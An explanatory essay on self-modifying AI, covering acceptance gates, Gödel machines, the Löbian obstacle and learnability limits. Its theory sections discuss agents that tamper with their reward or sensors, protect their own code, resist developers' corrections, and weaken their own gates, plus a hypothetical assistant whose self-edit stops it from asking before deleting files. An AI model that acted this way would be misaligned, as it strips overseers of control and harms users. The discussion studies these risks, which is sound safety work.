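# Separating adaptive from unsafe learning in AI systems that modify themselves

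## What self-modification is and what a boundary on it has to do

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to itself. It may change its weights (the numbers set by training), its memory, its tools, its instructions, the procedure by which it learns, or the rule by which it accepts further changes. Developers want such systems because new tasks and tools keep appearing after training ends, as *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) points out, and because retraining a large language model after every working session costs too much. But a system can also change itself for the worse, and the same change can make it both more useful and less reliable. A boundary is the line between changes that people should admit and those they should exclude. A gate is a procedure meant to apply that boundary by accepting or rejecting each proposed change.

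In ordinary training, people fix the learning procedure beforehand, including the architecture, the data, the update rule and when to stop. Training then changes the weights but not the procedure. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, observe that classical learning theory rests on this arrangement. A self-modifying learner still picks a predictor, but it may also choose its next family of predictors, update rule or approval rule. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which models the evolution of AI systems, describes improvement as becoming partly a decision of the system being improved.

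*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a working definition for agents, systems that use a language model to take actions such as running code. The agent's updates must depend on its own experience, persist, and alter its later behaviour, and the agent must have some means of starting its own learning. These definitions do not draw a sharp boundary. Wang and colleagues concede that a learner which only switches among candidate update rules is still an ordinary online learner with an added selection layer. Gao and colleagues grade systems from "proto-evolution" up to fully autonomous diagnosis and reconfiguration, which they regard as an aspiration more than a description of current practice.

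It is easier to distinguish a change to an agent's work from a change to the agent itself. A coding agent can repair a faulty program without changing itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) excludes AlphaEvolve because its search for better algorithms improves task programs but does not, by itself, change the agent. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) likewise excludes appending to a log under fixed rules, but includes learning a reusable procedure or changing how the memory works.

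### What can change

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a direct example of a change to weights. Open models of four sizes had access to their own weights in a programming session that blocked all the usual training methods, so every new value came from the model's own reasoning. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, produced an edit that raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen. That was the best of eight sessions, and in five of them the model withdrew its edit. A smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

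Most current systems change the harness rather than the weights. The harness is the software around the model that holds its prompts, memory, tools and control code. *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (2026) describes ReasoningBank, a memory system that condenses past successes and failures into short lessons and retrieves the relevant ones for later tasks. Wei and colleagues report that the coding agent Codex wrote its own spreadsheet tools in a simulated office workload. Its tool calls on the first task fell from 13 to 3, but its running time rose by 54.9%. A separate set of measurements, which does not fully agree with those figures, shows savings from the second task onward.

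Instructions and workflow range from a line in the prompt to the code that determines what the agent does next. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses MOSS, a system that lets agents in everyday use revise their own source code and tests each revision against failures from that use. Such edits can have large effects. Wei and colleagues report that HarnessOpt, which revises an agent's skills and the runtime code around them, raised one small model's score on a spreadsheet benchmark from 29.89% to 77.58%.

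*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a change to the learning procedure. Its program contains a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. In the researchers' runs, the meta agent acquired improvements such as persistent memory and performance tracking, and these still helped when the researchers moved it to a different domain. The meta agent could not change how new versions were evaluated or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which version to build on.

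The acceptance rule can change too. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, built a search that replaces the evaluators grading its own candidates. For a stretch of the search one evaluator stays frozen. At the end of the stretch a challenger takes over only if it scores higher against a fixed set of objective or human labels. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE the resulting agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, against 75.0% for a search whose evaluator never changed. (In that run challengers also got credit for rejecting work that the displaced evaluator had let through, so the yardstick was not wholly fixed.)

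Zhou and colleagues arrange the possible targets of self-modification by depth, with memory and tools near the surface, control code below them and weights at the bottom. A deeper change can influence more decisions and is harder to trace or undo, but depth alone does not make a change better or worse.

### The loop and the gate

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes self-modification as a repeating loop, which a hypothetical coding assistant illustrates.

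1. Act. The assistant works through 1,000 programming tasks under its present instructions.
2. Receive feedback. Test results and error messages show that it failed 300 of them.
3. Propose a change. From the record of those failures the assistant drafts a revision of its own instructions.
4. Select. A person or a program decides whether to keep the revision. Making no change is always among the options.
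5. Commit. The new instructions replace the old ones, and the next task starts from them.

The gate is at step 4. Zhou and colleagues write A for the current agent and à for the candidate. The next agent is à if the gate accepts the candidate and A if it does not. Until the commit, the candidate affects nothing outside its trial. After that, it affects the work that users receive and writes the next round of proposals.

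Systems differ in who or what operates the gate. *Raven* (2026) uses one agent to do the tasks, another to propose modifications and a fixed evaluator to measure the results. MOSS asks the user for approval and can roll back an update that fails its health checks. In Fan and colleagues' eight weight-editing sessions, the framework tested the edit once on reserved problems, and the model then chose whether to submit it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) treats the layer that approves self-edits as part of the agent, whereas Wei and colleagues let candidates revise their internal critics but never the final assessment. The disagreement matters because a system that can weaken or mislead its own gate has lost what may be called gate integrity.

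In Chen and colleagues' account, the selection step uses an estimate of how useful a change is and evidence that the change is authorized. Success on a task supports the estimate of usefulness, but it does not authorize the system to turn what worked once into a general rule.

Suppose the gate's evidence for the coding assistant is a second run over the same 1,000 tasks. The new instructions fix 60 of the 300 failures but break 21 of the 700 retained tasks, meaning those that had worked before. Cai and colleagues also split the overall change into repairs and breakages. Here, repairs add 6.0 percentage points and breakages subtract 2.1, so the success rate rises from 70.0% to 73.9%, a net gain of 39 tasks. In 18 of the 21 broken tasks, the new version gets the work wrong. In the other 3, it no longer asks before deleting files.

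### The two errors of a gate

A gate commits a false acceptance when it admits an unsafe change, and a false rejection when it refuses a change that is safe and useful. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026), a single-author preprint, formalizes these errors. In its setup, an oracle knows whether any proposed change is safe but takes too long to consult every time. The gate is a faster substitute, so it makes mistakes. At step n, its false acceptance rate, δₙ, is the probability that it accepts a proposal given that the proposal is unsafe. Its true positive rate, TPRₙ, is the probability that it accepts a proposal given that the proposal is safe, so it refuses safe proposals at a rate of 1 − TPRₙ.

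In a hypothetical example, 900 of 1,000 proposals are safe and 100 are unsafe, and the gate has a true positive rate of 90% and a false acceptance rate of 5%. On average, it will accept 810 safe changes and 5 unsafe ones, and reject 90 safe ones. Tightening the gate usually means accepting fewer unsafe changes but rejecting more safe ones.

A gate that rejects every change has no false acceptances, but in Scrivens's words it "accomplishes nothing". The coding assistant would still ask before deleting files and still fail 300 of every 1,000 tasks. The gate is also safe only in a narrow sense, because it prevents harm from new changes but does nothing about existing faults. Accepting every change avoids false rejections but has no other benefit. A useful boundary must therefore accept some changes, and a claim that a gate is safe means little without a figure for how much it rejects.

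Both errors accumulate over a long series of changes, so a rate that seems tolerable for one decision may be too high. If a gate has a false acceptance rate of 1% and its errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance of stopping every one of 100 unsafe proposals. Scrivens therefore requires the false acceptance rates to have a finite sum over an endless series. The true positive rates must also have an infinite sum, so that improvement never stops.

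Damage can also build up without any single decision that looks like a mistake. Wei and colleagues show that if each update may worsen performance on earlier tasks by a small allowance, the total loss can be as large as the sum of the allowances. Suppose the coding assistant goes through five rounds like the one above, each fixing 60 tasks and breaking 21, and the gate always compares the candidate with its immediate predecessor. The number of working tasks rises every round, from 700 at the start to 895 at the end, but in the worst case 105 of the original 700 no longer work. The gate would measure a loss of only 21 tasks each round, whereas comparing each candidate with the original assistant would show the losses accumulating.

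The reference system is the version that a gate compares a candidate against. Drift is change in behaviour that accumulates over many accepted modifications. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety needs checking both at each transition and across the sequence. Researchers use the term misevolution for a loss of safety that arises from an agent's own improvement process, without an attacker. Experiments are needed to determine how often this happens.

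### Where the boundary could lie

A boundary can be functional, limiting what the changed system does, or structural, limiting which of its parts can change. Cai and colleagues use a functional standard, under which a candidate is fit for adoption if it raises the expected reward over the whole range of tasks that users bring. Fan and colleagues also imposed structural limits. In their sessions, they blocked any edit to a model's input embedding, last normalisation or output layer (the parts where text enters the model and where its predictions come out), regardless of how the edit would have affected the answers.

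For the coding assistant, a functional rule might require it to keep asking before it deletes files. A structural rule might let it rewrite its instructions on coding style but not those on file handling. A reviewer can check the structural rule just by reading the edit. But a new line under coding style that tells the assistant to finish without interrupting the user would satisfy that rule and could well stop the assistant from asking before deletions. The functional rule covers the behaviour people care about, but the evidence that the assistant follows it is limited, because a trial covers 1,000 tasks and users will bring others.

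The two kinds of property are related. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the effect of the sentence "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more" depends on where the system keeps it. On a web page it is an untrusted claim, but as a workflow policy it can steer many later tasks and perhaps purchases. Wang and colleagues argue on other grounds that limits on objectives are not enough without structural conditions.

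"Functional evolution boundary" is not an established term, but it can reasonably mean a limit on self-driven change, stated in terms of what the changed system does. Writers on the subject use "boundary" for several things. Gao and colleagues, who say that the field is still negotiating its concepts, use it for the line between agents that count as self-evolving and agents that do not. Wang and colleagues use it for the line between self-changes that preserve the ability to learn and those that can destroy it.

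"Adaptive" and "unsafe" also need defining. Wei and colleagues use "self-evolution" for the process of updating and reserve "self-improvement" for a gain established by comparison, which requires a reference system and a set of tasks. Zhou and colleagues want the updated agent and a frozen copy tested on the same held-out tasks under matched conditions, because success on the task that prompted a change does not show that the agent has become better. "Unsafe" also requires a reference system, as well as a decision about which behaviours count. A paired test like the one Fan and colleagues use would count 60 of the coding assistant's answers that changed from wrong to right and 21 that changed from right to wrong. It would not separate the three unannounced deletions from the eighteen ordinary mistakes unless somebody had told the scorer that they differ.

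Whether the change to the assistant's instructions is adaptive or unsafe depends on a standard that the trial's counts cannot provide. Someone who counts working tasks will call it adaptive, citing 39 of them. Someone who holds that an assistant must never delete a user's files without asking will call it unsafe because of three cases, and would do so even if the change had fixed all 300 failures. A third person might want to know what was in the files. Some theorists doubt that any general procedure could settle every case, even if people agreed on a standard.

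## The view that a change must be proved to serve the present goal

Some theorists use proof to separate adaptive from unsafe learning. They hold that a system may change itself only when there is a proof, from stated axioms, that the change serves its present goal. Their reason is that a proof can cover every task, including those nobody has thought of, while a trial of 1,000 tasks doesn't establish what the coding assistant will do on the next one.

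The argument for requiring proof is that even a small rate of false acceptance adds up over many changes. If the axioms are true and the checker works, a gate that requires proof never accepts a change that harms the goal, however many changes it reviews. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but checking one is quick and mechanical, so the gate can accept a change from any source, even an untrusted one. But the gate also rejects every good change that lacks a proof. These false rejections are easiest to justify where a mistake could be permanent.

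Amin makes a recent version of this case in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*. Programs that can inspect and rewrite themselves have been hard to analyze in advance because the meaning of their code can change while they run. Amin argues that people can still prove properties of the whole system if every rewrite has to come with a proof, and that progress in software verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting.

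### The Gödel machine

The best-known design of this kind is much older. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that runs two programs side by side. One interacts with the world using any ordinary method, such as reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). The other, the proof searcher, looks for changes worth making. The machine may eventually rewrite both programs.

Before the machine starts, its designers write axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software (including the proof searcher), whatever the designers know about the environment, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and a utility function, which expresses the goal as a number to maximize. That number is typically the machine's expected total reward over its remaining lifetime, taking into account the resources that computation uses.

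The searcher runs many short programs, each of which writes out a candidate rewrite and a growing proof about it. These programs can extend a proof only in ways that keep it valid, for example by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so a false step cannot get in. After each attempt the machine can check whether the last line is what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

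u(switch to the rewrite at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

Here u is the utility function, and t₁ is slightly in the future because checking takes time. Once the machine has a proof of this line, it hands control to the rewrite, which can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms. It can also replace the utility function, but only if the new function is provably better according to the old one.

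Schmidhuber claims that a rewrite accepted in this way is globally optimal, because the right-hand side of the inequality, the value of not switching, already includes every better rewrite the machine might find by searching longer. Suppose a rewrite would raise expected reward from 100 to 110, but another hour of search is expected to yield one worth 130. Then waiting is worth more than 110, so the target theorem is false and the machine waits. The optimality is relative to the utility function, axioms and searcher that the machine started with, and the optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, so the machine has not necessarily found the best program there is.

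The search for a proof may also take a very long time. It divides the running time among proof-writing programs according to their starting probabilities, which are higher for shorter programs. If a suitable program has probability P and needs f steps, the search needs at most a small multiple of f/P steps. For a program of 20 instructions chosen from a set of ten, 1/P is 10²⁰. Schmidhuber hopes that early rewrites will speed up the search itself, and in simple settings this could work. Proving that a subroutine will run twice as fast may be easy even when nobody can calculate the total reward.

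Other improvements have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine ignores an improvement whose usefulness is among them. Schmidhuber does not see this, or a related result called Rice's theorem, as a problem. In his view, people could not do much with such an improvement either, because no one can know that a change is good if no one can prove it. But developers accept changes on the evidence of tests every day, and many of those changes work. Schmidhuber's own earlier practical systems kept or undid self-modifications according to measured reward, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system named after the Gödel machine, uses tests instead of proofs.

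### When an agent would keep its goal

The Gödel machine has a gate that stops it from making changes that harm its goal. An agent might not need a gate if it had no incentive to make such changes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent lacks that incentive. In the paper's model, each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the agent's next policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its next utility function. The agent can make any modification at any step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

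Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets the agent type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The numbers in the table are hypothetical. With γ at 0.9, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Good play is worth 6 and careless play 1.

| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it |
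| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | Future | Current or future | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Current | Future | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent types the command because it wants to be satisfied in the future, whatever the standard. After that it may play any move. Everitt and colleagues write that, in the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep enjoying its score and may be hard for people to stop. The ignorant agent does not take into account that the change will affect its play, so it is indifferent to the change and may make it by accident. Only the realistic agent reliably refuses, because it foresees that an agent satisfied with every position will play badly, and it judges that outcome by its current goal.

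Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function in all the situations it actually reaches. They admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since such agents maximize the same quantity that the paper uses to measure performance. The harder part of the theorem concerns ties. Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), had shown that an agent will not modify its utility function if it requires a strict gain before modifying itself. Everitt and colleagues drop that requirement and show that even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily makes only harmless changes.

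The Gödel machine's target theorem sets the same standard as the realistic agent, since both apply the present utility function to a forecast that accounts for the change. Neither result protects the inputs to that function, so the chess agent might leave its goal unchanged but tamper with the chessboard program so that it reports wins.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring examined such problems in a pair of papers. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives an agent a "delusion box" with which it can set its own inputs. The paper considers agents that seek reward, a particular goal, accurate prediction or new knowledge. The box undermines the aims of all but the knowledge seeker. The others can use it to give themselves high rewards, the appearance of success or inputs that are easy to predict, but an agent learns nothing new from inputs it wrote itself. The environment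 in the model can also read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. An agent that is already giving itself perfect rewards then has a motive to protect its code, because a rewrite might end them.

A proof requirement would not prevent a machine from tampering with its sensors to gain reward. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms raises total reward by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. He stipulates that only external inputs can change those bits, but a machine that acts on the world may be able to act on its own sensors. If so, it could correctly prove that tampering with them serves its goal. Schmidhuber accepts a similar outcome, writing that the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, if the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action forever.

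### The Löbian obstacle

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows what each modification will do. This assumption becomes doubtful when the successor reasons better than the agent. Vingean reflection is reasoning about a mind whose exact outputs the reasoner cannot predict. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers could not predict its moves against Garry Kasparov. They ran it anyway because they understood how it searched for moves and had good reason to believe that it was trying to win.

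*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains why a self-modifying agent needs to reason about its future versions. Some theoretical agents, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, assume that their future versions will choose well. In a framework that Orseau and Ring proposed, the agent treats its future versions as part of the environment and must convince itself that they will behave in desirable ways. It can then use the same methods to compare a radical redesign with no change at all. If those methods are proofs, however, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 poses an obstacle.

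Suppose agent A₁ reasons in a theory T, a consistent set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. A₁ takes an action only when T proves that the action serves its goal. It is considering replacing itself with A₀, a faster program that follows the same rule and also reasons in T. G(b) means "action b serves the goal", and □φ means "T proves φ".

1. From A₀'s code, A₁ can prove that A₀ takes an action b only if □G(b).
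2. To approve the replacement, A₁ wants to prove that if A₀ takes b, then G(b).
3. It therefore needs to get from □G(b) to G(b). Since it cannot foresee which actions will come up, it needs T to prove □G(b) → G(b) for every b. The general principle would be "whatever T proves is true".
4. Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.
5. So T proves □G(b) → G(b) only for those actions for which it already proves G(b). A₁ would have to settle every case beforehand, which is the work it wanted to hand over.

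The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then the theory T + ¬φ, which adds the assumption that φ is false, proves that T does not prove φ. This is equivalent to proving that T + ¬φ is consistent, so T + ¬φ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, T + ¬φ is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

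If T proved "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would prove 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore cannot prove, for every sentence, that if T proves it, it is true. An agent restricted to T cannot show in this way that even an exact copy of itself is trustworthy. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle.

Schmidhuber argues that the proof of a target theorem also covers all later self-changes, so no higher level of checking is needed. His optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but a person makes that assumption from outside the machine, which cannot prove it from those same axioms. This limit may do little harm when a rewrite speeds up a subroutine, because the machine only has to show that the new version gives the same results sooner. It matters more when a rewrite puts a new reasoner in charge to reach conclusions the old one never considered, which is the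 sort of change people want from a self-improving system.

### Ways around the obstacle

An agent "tiles" if the properties that matter persist as it changes or builds successors, like a floor on which every tile has the same shape. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff began the formal study of tiling in 2013 with agents that must prove that their actions are acceptable.

One approach gives each generation a slightly weaker theory than the last. Let T₁ be T plus an axiom stating that everything T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉. After 100 replacements, the agent reasons in T and cannot approve another successor by this method. No agent in the series can approve a successor with an equal or stronger theory, which is a problem for self-improvement. A refinement replaces the number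 of levels with an unspecified finite number, so that every generation can use the same theory. The guarantee still covers only a finite number of steps, and the theory does not specify how many.

A₁could also settle for proving only that A₀ never acts without a proof in T and never builds a successor that lacks this restriction. A₁ can verify both conditions by reading A₀'s code, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. But A₁ still has no proof that A₀'s actions will serve the goal, only that A₀ will be as careful as A₁. The rule also locks T in place, so no later agent could improve its basic logic.

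If T cannot justify full trust and the designers build it in anyway, the result is the procrastination paradox. An agent has to press a button at some point, and it does not matter when. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or wait, and that tomorrow's version will wait only if it has proved that someone will press the button later. Since the agent trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, and it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button. A proof-based agent can therefore have too little trust in its successors or too much, and it is hard to find a principled amount in between.

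The obstacle may be less serious for decisions that involve probabilities, as most real ones do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though he did not show that such agents tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its evidence. These results advance the theory of ideal agents, but they lack the certainty that made proof attractive as a boundary, and they do not yet provide a usable check on proposed changes.

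Designers can also avoid the problem altogether by keeping the checker fixed and letting the system change everything else. The people who installed the checker then vouch for T, so the system doesn't have to. I think this makes the obstacle a much weaker objection to proof-carrying changes in ordinary software.

 The obstacle keeps its full force for a system that may rewrite its own standard of proof.

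### Large networks, imperfect agents and bad goals

Nobody has produced such a proof for a large neural network. When Fan and colleagues let a 27-billion-parameter model edit its own weights, their evidence was a test on held-out problems. Size is one difficulty. Another is that a target theorem about the coding assistant would need axioms specifying which requests users will make and what counts as serving them, and nobody knows how to write those axioms.

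Proof is more practical for the software around the model. Suppose the assistant can delete files only through one function in its control code. A developer could then try to prove that the code never reaches that function without first asking the user. Such a proof would hold whatever the model wrote, and a gate that required it would have prevented the three unannounced deletions. But it would have done nothing about the eighteen tasks that the new version got wrong.

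The researchers who studied the Löbian obstacle did not expect AI systems to run on formal logic. One of them, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that practical advanced systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based". He used logic as a model because he expected any general AI to have to manage uncertainty without being able to work out everything that follows from what it knows.

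An agent of that sort will not always choose the best action, as Everitt and colleagues' theorem requires. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if it falls slightly short. Their "ε-optimizer" starts with a policy whose expected value, discounted from the first step, is within ε of the best possible. At step t, the value it loses by having modified itself can be as large as

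min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) )

The first term comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, so a loss of ε/γ^(t−1) counts as only ε when the agent makes its first choice. The second term is the most value that any agent could lose, which is 100 when γ is 0.99. With that γ and an ε of 0.01, the bound is about 0.03 at step 101 and 1.5 at step 501, and it reaches 100 by step 918. An ε-optimizer that cannot modify itself never loses more than 0.01.

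This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that real agents need not do so badly. Their analysis assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time, that modifications don't directly affect the environment or utility, and that no one can intervene to correct the agent. Whether the loss matters also depends on why the agent discounts the future. If people care as little about later steps as the agent does, they lose only ε. But if they built in the discount because planning far ahead was too hard, the agent may sacrifice most of what they wanted.

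By contrast, an agent that optimizes perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal, belief or discount factor does not deteriorate over time, because it never makes a change that looks worse by its own nearly correct standards. This partly supports demanding proof, which rules out careless choices and leaves only mistakes in the axioms. But the loss can be large even if it does not grow, so a machine that reasons flawlessly from slightly false axioms about its environment could still do very badly. If the agent's probabilities for what happens next are off by as much as 0.01, the same γ bounds the loss at 99.5 out of 100 from the first step, and Tětek and colleagues show that this bound is at most twice the true worst case.

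A proof also does not improve the goal. Suppose the coding assistant's utility function counts only working tasks, and the proportions in its trial hold for all the tasks it will meet. The assistant could prove that its new instructions are an improvement, because they gain 60 tasks for every 21 they lose, and the deleted files would not alter the conclusion. It could also prove that a developer who restored the old instructions would lower its utility. Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist such a correction. An agent designed to learn its goal from people by updating its utility function over time would have reason to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

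## The view that a change must leave the system able to learn and be corrected

A change can leave a system less able to learn even when the system has proved that the change serves its current goal. Wang and colleagues hold that a boundary between adaptive and unsafe learning should prevent that loss. They first posted their paper in October 2025 under the title *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* and published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

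The tension in the original title is between doing better now and being able to learn later. A larger family of predictors usually fits the data at hand more closely, so a system that values a good fit has a reason to enlarge its family. Past a certain size, though, a good fit is no longer evidence that the system will do well on new cases. Demanding a proof does not remove the problem. In the paper's model, the system makes a change only when it can prove an immediate gain in utility, and it can still lose the ability to learn. (A Gödel machine, which counts lifetime reward, could in principle charge itself for the lost learning, but only if its axioms described that loss.)

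### How many examples are enough

Learning theorists have a standard definition of successful learning, "probably approximately correct" or PAC. Some unknown distribution generates cases, each with an input and a right answer. The risk of a predictor h, written R(h), is its expected error on a new case. The learner sees m cases and picks a predictor from a family H. The family is PAC learnable if some learning procedure meets any tolerance ε and any failure probability δ once m is large enough. Meeting them means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen predictor satisfies

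R(chosen predictor) ≤ lowest risk in H + ε

Suppose the best predictor in H errs on 10% of cases, and ε and δ are both 0.05. Then, with probability at least 95%, the learner will choose a predictor that errs on no more than 15%. The guarantee is "distribution-free" when the same sample size m works for every distribution, so nobody needs to know which distribution the cases come from. The guarantee is only relative to the best predictor in H, which may itself be bad.

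Whether such an m exists depends on the capacity of the family of predictors, which theorists measure by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A family shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points yes or no, some predictor in the family gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter. For example, the predictors that answer yes to every number at or above some threshold, and no to the rest, have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single point either label, but none of them answers yes to the smaller of two numbers and no to the larger. Predictors that answer yes wherever a polynomial of degree k or less is positive have a VC dimension of k + 1.

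A polynomial of degree 99 can match any labels on 100 points, even labels from coin flips, so a perfect match on those points is no reason to trust it on the next one. A perfect match on 10,000 points would be strong evidence, because polynomials of that degree cannot match most labellings of 10,000 points. A family of functions is PAC learnable for every distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to that dimension.

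### Five kinds of change and one boundary

Wang and colleagues sort self-modification into five axes and ask what each does to this guarantee.

| Axis | What the system rewrites | How it affects the guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Representational | The family of predictors, or the features they use | Directly, by enlarging the family |
| Architectural | Wiring, depth, width, memory addressing | Each architecture defines a family, so the same rule applies |
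| Algorithmic | Update rule, step sizes, stopping time | Cannot rescue a family of infinite capacity; harmless in a finite one if the system still finds the best fit |
| Metacognitive | The rule that selects and approves changes | Lets more or fewer families through |
| Substrate | The machine and memory that the system runs on | Matters if it alters what the system can compute or which predictors it can use |

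Most of the table depends on the reachable family, which is the set of predictors a system could come to use by following its own rule for changing itself. This family depends on the rule as much as on the system's abilities. If a system could adopt any polynomial but its rule excludes every degree above 9, its reachable family has a capacity of 10.

The central theorem is that a self-modifying system keeps distribution-free guarantees if and only if the reachable family, taken as a whole, has a finite VC dimension. If it does, a large enough sample brings the measured errors of all reachable predictors close to their true errors simultaneously. The predictor that best fits the sample is then nearly the best one the system has, however it has changed itself. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for every number k there are k points that the reachable predictors can label in every possible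 way. A learner facing such a set is known to need a number of cases at least proportional to k/ε. Because k can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of cases is enough.

A system could move from adaptive to unsafe learning even if no single step looks wrong. Suppose it fits polynomials to 150 training cases, starting with constants and moving to a higher degree whenever that improves the fit. Its capacity is finite at each step, but by degree 149 it can match every label, including mistaken ones, and its rule would let it continue if more cases arrived. The set of models it could reach therefore includes all polynomials and has infinite capacity.

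The capacity limit must apply to the union of the system's families, not just to each family separately. Suppose each family contains just one predictor, which answers yes on a certain finite list of inputs and no on everything else. Each family then has a capacity of zero, because one predictor cannot shatter even a single point. But a system free to choose the list can memorize any data, and the union of its families has infinite capacity. An earlier version of the paper stated the theorem family by family, although its proofs assumed that all the families lay inside one limited collection. The published version states it for the union and includes a warning in the appendix that bounding every individual architecture does not bound the union. Choosing among versions of a system is another way of fitting the data, so checking the size of each new version does not establish that the theorem's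 condition is met.

Wang and colleagues prove that a system will cross the line by itself if two conditions hold. First, from every state, some change must add capacity and fit all the current data. Second, the system's utility must reward capacity as well as fit. Every such change then provably raises utility, so the system keeps accepting them without end. Few designers would reward capacity for its own sake, and the researchers use that assumption only for this result. Their theorem also covers utilities without such a bonus, since a rule that merely permits ever larger families also has unbounded reach.

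Finite capacity does not guarantee that a system can still learn after it changes the machine it runs on. The threshold predictors have a VC dimension of 1 and are easy to learn on an ordinary computer. But if the system moves to a machine with a fixed number of memory states, some training histories that call for different thresholds must leave it in the same state. It will then be wrong after at least one of them, and more data will not help. An agent that trimmed its memory to save money could therefore lose the ability to learn, even though its family of predictors had not grown.

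### A gate with two conditions

The theorem describes a boundary, and Wang and colleagues also propose a gate to apply it, which they call Two-Gate. (Cai and colleagues use the same name for a different rule.) It compares the current predictor with the candidate on n validation cases that played no part in training, and accepts the candidate only if both of these conditions hold:

1. The candidate's measured error is lower than the current predictor's by at least 2ε + τ.
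2. The candidate's family lies inside a fixed collection of predictors with a capacity of at most K, which the developers chose before seeing the validation data.

ε is an error term and τ is the real improvement the developers require. The gate includes 2ε because both measurements can be wrong, in opposite directions. If ε is 0.04, a current predictor with a measured error of 0.30 may have a true error of 0.26, and a candidate measured at 0.25 may have a true error of 0.29. The apparent gain of five percentage points would then be a loss of three. If all measurements are within ε of the truth, a measured gain of at least 2ε + τ means that the true risk has fallen by at least τ.

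The capacity cap makes that proviso reasonable. With probability 1 − δ, every predictor in the fixed collection has a measured error within ε of its true error, where, ignoring constants,

ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

With 10,000 validation cases and 95% confidence, ε is about 0.04 at a capacity of 10 and about 0.32 at a capacity of 1,000. If τ is 0.01, the required measured gain is about 8 percentage points for the smaller collection and about 64 for the larger one. With the larger collection, a predictor that errs on 30% of cases could never be replaced, because even a perfect predictor would gain only 30 points.

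Because the bound covers the whole collection, developers can use the same validation cases for one candidate after another. The risk of a misleading sample stays at 5% for the entire series. This advantage disappears if anyone adjusts the collection, the cap or the margins after looking at the validation data. It also depends on the system being unable to loosen the gate, a condition that the published version states explicitly.

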